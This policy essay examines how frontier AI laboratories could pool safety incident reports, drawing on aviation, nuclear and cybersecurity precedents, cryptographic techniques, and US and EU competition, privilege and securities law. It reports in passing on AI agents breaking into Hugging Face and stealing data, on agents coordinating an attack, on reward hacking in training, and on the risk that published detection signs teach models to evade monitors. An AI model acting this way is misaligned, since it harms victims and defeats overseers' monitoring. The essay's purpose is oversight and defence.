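The FAA and the American aviation industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. NASA's reporting scheme collects individuals' accounts, whereas ASIAS also pools data from flight recorders. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the programme. Each airline owns the data it submits, and no other participant can see it directly. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the written reports with recorder and surveillance data. An airline can then compare its own record with an anonymous industry norm.

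According to NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, the FAA pays for the programme, but the programme's rules forbid anyone to use the data for punishment. This removes one reason to hide a problem. Recorder data are also harder to slant in a participant's favour than a written report is. The number of participants, which NBAA (2019) put at 47 airlines and 88 business operators, helps keep each one anonymous.

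The programme has led to specific changes. According to ASIAS's timeline, its first study examined cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground, and led a joint safety team of government and industry to adopt three new measures in 2009. The evidence that the programme reduced deaths is weaker. MITRE (2021) cites an 83% fall in the fatality risk of American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, and partly credits the joint safety team. But ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can't explain much of that fall, and MITRE has an interest in the programme's reputation.

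A collision near Washington in January 2025 showed the limits of pooled data. An army helicopter hit an airliner, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, reports the agency's count of earlier close calls, based on FAA data for two helicopter routes in the area. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times.

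*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that ASIAS's first estimates conflicted with later ones. One system recorded 390 encounters a month and another about 66, because they counted encounters within different distances. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for analysing the data too little and acting too late. According to FedScoop, the NTSB also found that limited access to the data had made the danger harder to see.

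AI laboratories would immediately face the same problem, since one may count incidents while another counts runs. They would need to agree on definitions before pooling data, and to name someone who must act when the numbers look bad.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. INPO collects operating data from every plant and sends teams to review them on site. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that staff at a station can compare its reactors, while a utility's head office can compare all its stations and see performance across the industry. In their reviews, which are not public, the teams record any serious gap as an area for improvement.

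INPO relies on peer pressure. The industry gave it authority to press individual members to change, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. Chief executives must attend a meeting on plant evaluations, where those whose plants perform poorly have to answer for it (Claims Journal, 2010). One utility's chairman said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units. Insurers add financial pressure by consulting INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

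Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. That record can't show how much INPO contributed, because regulation continued throughout and no utilities stayed outside INPO for comparison. Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members have a commercial reason to learn from one another.

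AI laboratories have less reason to share safety findings than nuclear utilities do. Utilities have traditionally sold electricity in separate territories, so sharing a lesson with another plant rarely lost them customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Utilities also believe that one bad accident could ruin them all. AI companies may come to believe the same after the events of 2026, but a company that expects to gain from a rival's disgrace will share less.

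INPO is also struggling to attract newcomers. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. A consultant told Camacho that new companies haven't yet seen the benefits and tend to regard membership as red tape. A voluntary body for AI could likewise attract the established laboratories but not the fastest-moving start-ups.

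### Cybersecurity's traffic lights

Information sharing and analysis centres pass warnings about attacks between organisations, often within one industry. The centre holds the reports its members send and forwards them according to a label that the sender chooses. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines the labels:

- *Red:* only the individual recipients may see the information.
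- *Amber+strict:* recipients may share it within their own organisation if others need to know.
- *Amber:* recipients may also share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- *Green:* recipients may share it with their wider community, but not through public channels.
- *Clear:* anyone may share it.

If a laboratory sends a report marked amber to a sharing centre, the centre's managers may pass it to the members. If the report is marked amber+strict, they must get the laboratory's permission first. A careless sender can share information more widely than intended, because a green label that names no community allows sharing with everyone who works in cyber defence, and listeners may treat an unlabelled remark in a meeting as public.

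FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the international standard behind the labels, allows a sender to add further limits. A laboratory could use this to restrict a report to the recipient's safety and security staff and keep it from the people who train models. This would be useful, though the sender could not easily check that the recipient had complied.

The labels are not legally binding, so the system depends on trust and on any contracts the members sign. Its effect is hard to measure, because a company seldom knows which attack a warning prevented. By 2022 security teams had used the labels for nearly two decades, which suggests that the teams find them workable but does not show that the labels make anyone safer.

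Several proposals would extend this model to AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for frontier developers and data-centre operators. It argues that the version in the government's AI Action Plan covers critical industries that use AI but not the companies that build it. Companies would contribute incident reports and details of new attack methods, and agencies would contribute intelligence about the attackers. This exchange suits thefts and sabotage by outsiders better than break-ins by a laboratory's own models, about which an intelligence agency may have little information to contribute.

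For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the supplier whose open test environment affected four laboratories. They disclose that some of the paper's recommendations could bring the company business, but they don't give incident sharing as an example.

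### Counting together without showing the counts

Laboratories can also compute some joint results without giving any intermediary their raw figures. Three techniques from cryptography and statistics are relevant.

Secret sharing lets several parties learn a total without revealing what each contributed. Suppose laboratories A, B and C have had 4, 11 and 2 incidents. They agree to start again from 0 after 99, so that 104 becomes 4. Each splits its count into three numbers that look random, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two laboratories.

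| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 into | 61 | 27 | 16 |
| B splits 11 into | 35 | 90 | 86 |
| C splits 2 into | 48 | 73 | 81 |
| Each announces its column's sum | 44 | 90 | 83 |

The announced sums add up to 217, which is 17 on the clock. A has seen only 35 from B and 48 from C, and those numbers are consistent with any counts.

The total still reveals some information. A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C have 13 between them. With only two laboratories, the method gives no protection, because each can work out the other's count exactly. With three, any two that share their counts with each other can work out the third's. A change in membership can also reveal a count. If C leaves and the others repeat the sum, the total falls from 17 to 15, which shows that C had 2.

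Two laboratories can use private set intersection to find out which faulty test environments they have in common. They might instead try to compare hashes of the environments' names, which are fixed-length codes that a standard formula produces from text. Although nobody can run the formula backwards, anyone can apply it to guessed names and look for matching hashes. A computer that tries ten million names a second would get through all of the roughly 309 million possible names of six lower-case letters in about half a minute.

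Two laboratories can use secret numbers to find the names that appear on both their lists. Each laboratory converts its names into numbers by an agreed formula, raises each number to its own secret power, divides the result by an agreed prime, and sends the remainder to the other. The other laboratory raises what it receives to its own secret power and again takes the remainder. The order of the two powers doesn't matter, so a name on both lists produces the same final number. For example, if a name becomes 3, laboratory A's secret power is 5, laboratory B's is 7, and the prime is 23, then A sends 13, which B turns into 9, and B sends 2, which A also turns into 9. Real systems use far larger numbers so that neither side can work out the other's secret power.

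The laboratories would do better to compare one company's list of faulty environments with the other's list of every environment it has used. If they compare only faulty ones, they find a match only after both have discovered the fault. In July 2026, a comparison with Anthropic's list of faulty environments could have alerted another Irregular customer that had not yet noticed the fault. Both lists would have to use the supplier's names for the environments, because a match requires identical text.

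Differential privacy protects published statistics by adding random noise. Adding or removing one entry can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. For a total, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*/ε, where *s* is the most that one entry could change the total.

If the goal is to hide whether one particular incident happened, *s* is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A true total of 17 would be reported as between about 14 and 20 in 95% of cases, which is still useful. But a reader who knows that the other laboratories had almost no incidents could tell that the remaining one had many.

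If a laboratory's count could be anything up to 50, hiding all of it requires *s* = 50 and noise with a standard deviation of about 71. If five laboratories had ten incidents each, the true total would be 50, but the published figure would often be below zero or above 100. At the same average of ten incidents per laboratory, about 71 laboratories would have to take part before the standard deviation of the noise fell to a tenth of the total. Aviation has enough companies to make this almost practical, but frontier AI has too few.

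Repeated publication weakens the protection. If the laboratories publish the same total 12 times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results and cut the noise from 1.4 to about 0.4.

A newer approach uses sealed hardware to run one company's software on another's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outside testers ran confidential questions on a Gemini Flash Lite model. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, used only public material.

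Laboratories could adapt this arrangement to run one company's incident detector over another's transcripts and return the matches only to the transcripts' owner. Neither company would have to show the other its detector or transcripts. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the testers still had to trust Google. The trial also ran on Google's own cloud service, so a competitor would probably want a neutral host.

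### False and missing figures

None of these techniques checks whether the inputs are true. If B enters 1 instead of 11, the three laboratories get a total of 7 and nobody notices. A laboratory that has never searched its transcripts can honestly enter zero, because it has found nothing. A laboratory could also fill its list of test environments with guesses to find out which ones a rival uses.

An outside auditor could check each figure on the laboratory's premises before the calculation. Laboratories should also submit the number of runs they searched and the share of planted cases they found. The IAPS paper suggests that independent auditors could help detect misreporting, and that legal penalties would encourage companies to set up proper reporting processes.

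Even accurate incident totals have limited value. An engineer who learns that three companies had 17 incidents still doesn't know how to prevent the next one. A company that had an incident has to write an explanation of it and let a competitor read it.

### When everyone can guess the source

Removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity when the group has only five or six members. The IAPS paper notes that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran. Anyone in the industry would know which company was behind an anonymous report of agents that organised an attack through a message board.

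An intermediary could wait until two laboratories report similar failures and then describe them together. This would protect both laboratories, but a warning about an open sandbox is much less useful after two months. Anonymity is therefore better suited to near misses and general patterns. For a serious fault that other companies may share, the intermediary should send the warning immediately and accept that readers may guess its source. The paper proposes giving trustworthy government bodies the unredacted names in any case, so anonymity would protect a company's reputation among competitors without hiding its identity from officials.

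### Free riding

A laboratory that reads everyone else's reports and contributes none is free riding. Suppose a laboratory loses 3 units in staff time and competitive advantage by contributing a useful report, and each of its four competitors gains 2 units from it. If all five contribute, each gains 8 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 5. A laboratory that contributes nothing while the others contribute has a net gain of 8. Every laboratory therefore has an incentive to withhold its report, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

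Under the reciprocity rule in the IAPS paper, only developers that contribute information receive it. A developer that withholds information then gets a payoff of 0, while one that contributes alongside the others still gets 5. But a developer that contributes alone gets −3, so nobody wants to go first. The paper proposes that developers commit together in advance.

Under a reciprocal arrangement, a company could send a trivial report and receive four good ones, so the intermediary would have to judge quality. It should give credit for a thorough search that found nothing, or companies with good safety records would have little to offer. A more serious weakness is that a laboratory that misses a warning may keep running a faulty test, which may harm an outside company that had no say in the arrangement. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer, even though this allows some free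 riding, while detailed reports and benchmarks should be reserved for contributors.

### Findings that help rivals and attackers

Some findings can't be shared in useful detail without helping competitors commercially. If a laboratory explains which training tasks rewarded cheating and how it repaired them, a competitor may end up with a model that is both safer and better at its work. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's November study. The laboratory could withhold such details until its methods are out of date, or let an intermediary confirm that a training fix worked without describing it. Either choice slows the spread of a safety improvement, so the laboratory should have to justify the delay to someone outside the company.

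Shared findings can also help attackers. Describing a flaw becomes much safer once the affected companies have repaired it, but the signs used for detection stay sensitive for longer, because an attacker who knows them can avoid them. Signs published on the open web may also end up in later models' training data, and those models could learn what monitors look for.

The intermediary is also a target for hackers. When hackers probed METR in May 2026, it turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the extent of the attack. A sharing centre that had to do the same could be unable to send warnings just when its members needed them. A breach would expose less if the centre held only the middle version of each report and left the transcripts, checkpoints and training records with the laboratories that made them.

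## Competition law, liability and other legal limits on sharing

Even after a laboratory removes the trade secrets from a report, its lawyers may advise against sending it to a competitor, usually because of competition law. A conversation that spreads a safety warning can also help rivals avoid competing. For example, if five laboratories each know that the others will not release a new model before March, none needs to hurry, and customers wait longer for a better product.

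### What competition law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then argue that it also had benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them.

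Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, which are not illegal in themselves. Courts ask what the information concerns, how recent it is, whether it identifies individual companies and how many companies compete in the market. With so few frontier laboratories, almost any detailed figure would identify its source. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement, for example if two companies discuss release dates and then both delay their releases.

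Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without an agreement. The EU's highest court has held that a single meeting can be enough, and it presumes that a company that hears a rival's plans will take them into account. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that EU officials take a similar view of pricing algorithms, where exchanging information can be enough without a formal agreement. Cooperation can still be lawful if the companies prove that it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market.

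Under competition law, the riskiest subjects for laboratories to discuss are prices, costs, output and future plans, including release dates. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity work. It treats discussions of model capabilities, training investment and the pace of development as legally riskier.

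Sending data through an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on claims that the hotels had supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas a year earlier. An intermediary that collects reports of faults in test environments is very different from the pricing software in these cases, but it would be much more similar if it also collected planned release dates.

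### A fault, a detection method and a delay

If a laboratory discovers that a supplier's test environment has an open internet connection and warns the supplier's other customers, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition, because the warning doesn't change prices or hold back any product. The laboratory should leave its unreleased model's capabilities and launch date out of the warning. Each customer should also decide for itself whether to keep using the supplier, because if they agreed to drop it together, the supplier could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

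Sharing a detection method is usually safe too, since it helps every recipient make a better product, but an agreement about what to do with the method can be unlawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Laboratories could similarly share a monitor, but they shouldn't promise one another not to build a better one. They could also face a complaint if they denied smaller competitors a method those companies needed to sell a safe product.

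An agreement between companies to delay a release until a fault is fixed carries far more legal risk than sharing findings, because it directly restricts what they sell. A court might find it illegal without examining its effects. Even if the court does examine them, under the rule of reason, a safety argument may fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

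Some specialists think an agreement on a narrow delay would survive an antitrust challenge. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also relies on a doctrine that permits restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. That defence would be a better fit for a promise not to use a shared test environment until its owner repairs it than for a promise to hold back every new model.

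Laboratories can avoid most of the competition-law risk by telling one another about a fault but deciding separately how to respond, without disclosing their new release dates. But a laboratory that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government order to delay would solve that problem without an agreement between the companies.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test how far laboratories can legally cooperate. Paying subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They rely largely on public statements made six days earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of other laboratories expressed support. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company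 slowing down on its own. Their complaint is about companies slowing down together, so a win for them would not make it illegal to share a warning about a faulty sandbox.

### The missing guidance

American companies had more official advice until 2023, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew statements on health care that companies in other industries had also used as a guide. The statements described a safety zone for surveys of prices and costs. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old, with at least five companies contributing and none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. Those conditions would have suited annual incident statistics better than urgent warnings.

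In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but did not say whether or when they would issue one, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). They do not appear to have issued one since.

A company can still ask the antitrust agencies for their view of a specific plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has resumed issuing its letters. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, both procedures often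 take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. Laboratories could avoid a separate review for each incident by asking once about a standing arrangement. In 2000 the department gave a business review letter to an electricity research group that wanted to share information about cyberattacks.

Enforcement officials have mostly said that safety work needs no new exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. He also referred to a 2014 joint statement by the department and the FTC, which said that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile to requests for an exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he argued that companies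 that want both new regulation and an exemption are asking for protection from new competitors.

A court may find official statements persuasive, but they don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. A company can limit private claims to actual damages by registering a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial. It suits a formal joint project better than informal contact, such as a phone call between two engineers.

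### A bill on AI security risks

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would go further than guidance by letting companies exchange information and help one another with six kinds of AI security risk. One is the potential for AI to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, including through deceptive or unauthorised activity. The bill expressly covers training and testing, so it would probably protect a detailed warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

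Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing a model. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. That could be difficult for a laboratory that would gain time to catch up with its rivals. Even if the companies acted in good faith, the department could ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it would probably increase overall risk, for instance by keeping a useful defensive tool off the market.

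Companies receiving information would need internal controls on its use. Restricting an incident report to safety and security staff would be a sensible way to comply. Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) stresses that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would remain illegal.

The exemption covers only competition law. A laboratory that shared a report could still face claims over users' privacy or a broken confidentiality agreement, and the bill does not preserve legal privilege.

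The proposed antitrust exemption for AI is not yet law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the exemption could still change or be dropped.

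### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Schiff and Banks modelled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they exchange technical details of cyber threats and defences. Such an exchange doesn't violate competition law, and nobody can sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act also preserves privilege and trade-secret protection for shared information. But that clause concerns information that companies give to the federal government, so a laboratory can't safely rely on it when sending a privileged report to a competitor.

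Congress has let the Act lapse twice:

- It expired on 30 September 2025.
- In November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- After a second short lapse, a law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively until 30 September, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.
- The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

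The Act was therefore in force at the start of December but due to expire within days. The House's version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal because of free-speech concerns. These repeated deadlines make it hard to build a permanent sharing scheme on the Act, because a company's lawyers can't promise that next month's report will have the same protection.

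Whether the Act covers misbehaviour by a developer's own model is untested. It defines a cybersecurity threat, roughly, as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker or an outsider, and the theft of data from Hugging Face fits it well. OpenAI could probably have relied on the Act to tell competitors which flaws the agents exploited and what their traffic looked like.

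The Act is a much poorer fit for findings about why the attack happened. A finding that impossible tasks led agents to cheat, or that a model explains away signs that its target is real, is not obviously a technical description of a threat. Just Security says without qualification that the Act doesn't cover the current AI risks. That seems too broad for information about a break-in, but about right for what a laboratory learns about its model's behaviour, which is often what competitors most need.

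The liability protection also covers only the act of sharing. OpenAI would be protected from a lawsuit over the warning it sent, but Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in.

### Reviews as evidence

A review can become evidence in a liability lawsuit. Plaintiffs in US courts can demand relevant internal documents, including drafts and messages. Under federal rules, they generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, but many courts don't extend that protection to the analysis that led to the repair. If an engineer writes "we ignored this alert in June" in a review, a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to read that sentence to a jury.

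Companies try to keep their findings from being disclosed in litigation by having lawyers direct the investigation. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the opposing party can still seek transcripts and network logs.

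A safety review is also hard to present as legal work, because a responsible developer would carry it out even if nobody sued. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from a security firm. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand the report over, finding that it would have obtained a similar report anyway. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

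Some companies run two investigations, one to find and repair a fault and another to inform their lawyers' advice. The lawyers' investigation stays protected from disclosure, and engineers can write freely about the fault in the other if they accept that a court may read it. This duplicates work and tempts companies to put their most candid analysis in the lawyers' investigation, where competitors will not see it.

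Sending a privileged analysis to a competitor usually waives attorney–client privilege. Work-product protection normally survives unless the material is likely to reach an opponent in litigation. Companies with a common legal interest can share some privileged material without losing the privilege, but a common interest in safer models is probably not enough. A laboratory should therefore share the facts, the search method and the engineering fix, but withhold its lawyers' assessment of who is to blame. Other laboratories lose little, since they can search their own records without that assessment.

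### Users, victims and partners

Removing names from transcripts of ordinary use may not protect users' privacy. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be recognisable. Under European data protection law, the laboratory would need a legal basis for sharing such a transcript and could share no more personal data than the purpose required. A description of the model's behaviour, or an invented conversation that triggers the same fault, will usually be just as useful to a competitor.

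Test transcripts carry less privacy risk than user conversations, but they can still contain personal data. One of Anthropic's models read an individual's personal information during a computer break-in, and the transcript then included it. Keeping user conversations for future reviews also puts users at risk, because litigants can request them. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

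Victims may want confidentiality because a report that names a company and describes its weak point could lead to another attack before the company fixes it. The laboratory can warn others about the technique without naming the victim, as Anthropic did when it withheld most of its transcripts in July.

Contracts with evaluation partners can also restrict sharing. A supplier may owe each customer confidentiality about its tests, even when several customers have the same fault. The parties could agree in advance that the supplier may tell every user of an environment about a fault within a day, as long as it doesn't identify the customer that found it. The contract could also let that customer tell the other users if the supplier is slow.

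### What investors learn

Listed US companies have to report significant risks publicly to investors, which could offer a way round these restrictions, but their filings include little about particular AI failures. A 2026 study found that US company filings specifically identified only 4 of 307 AI incidents, or about 1.3%.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a more forgiving test, which counts an incident as disclosed if a company's filings mentioned that type of risk before or after it happened. Of 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. When the researchers sorted risks into seven broad domains, 42% of the incidents they analysed had no matching disclosure. When they accepted a mention of any AI harm, 26% still had none. The method favours the companies, since an incident involving several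 of them counts as disclosed if just one mentioned the risk.

The two results measure different things, because a company can pass the broader test by warning that its AI may produce harmful answers, even if it describes no actual incident. Leaving out an incident does not necessarily break the law, since an error that matters a great deal to one user may be too small to affect the share price of a trillion-dollar company. But a competitor looking for faults to check for in its own models would learn almost nothing from these filings.

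Securities law can also discourage private sharing. Clubic reported that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock-market listings in summer 2026. If a listed laboratory told competitors that a fault was serious while assuring investors that its safeguards worked well, shareholders could use the private warning against it. Its lawyers will want the two statements to agree, which may delay the warning.

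### Obstacle or excuse

A Just Security article calls fear of competition law a central reason that laboratories don't work together more on security. It says company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts directly because the rules are too unclear. The best evidence is testimony from the Frontier Model Forum's director about distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. The director said members had talked cautiously about how to identify it but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The article discloses that its authors' institute had drafted its own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, which gives them an interest in the argument.

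OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Enforcers have their own reason to take this position, since an exemption would limit their discretion.

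Competition law is an obstacle to joint delays. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and the lawsuit over the proposed slowdown followed within a week. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption for such delays. The companies' need for an exemption to delay jointly is little evidence about whether they can legally exchange incident reports.

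Competition law is a poor explanation for why laboratories were silent about incidents in 2026. A laboratory that fears discussing a technical warning privately with rivals can publish it instead, with very little competition risk. Yet Google and OpenAI each waited for press attention before confirming an incident. Concerns about embarrassment, lawsuits and commercial advantage explain these choices better.

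Some caution is still sincere, particularly at small companies that can't afford a long legal review. The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce it by updating their 2014 statement to say that faults in test environments, signs of misbehaviour and detection methods are generally safe to share. That would not stop private lawsuits, but it would give company lawyers guidance to rely on while Congress decides on the bill. Competition law would then be a much less convincing excuse for sharing little.
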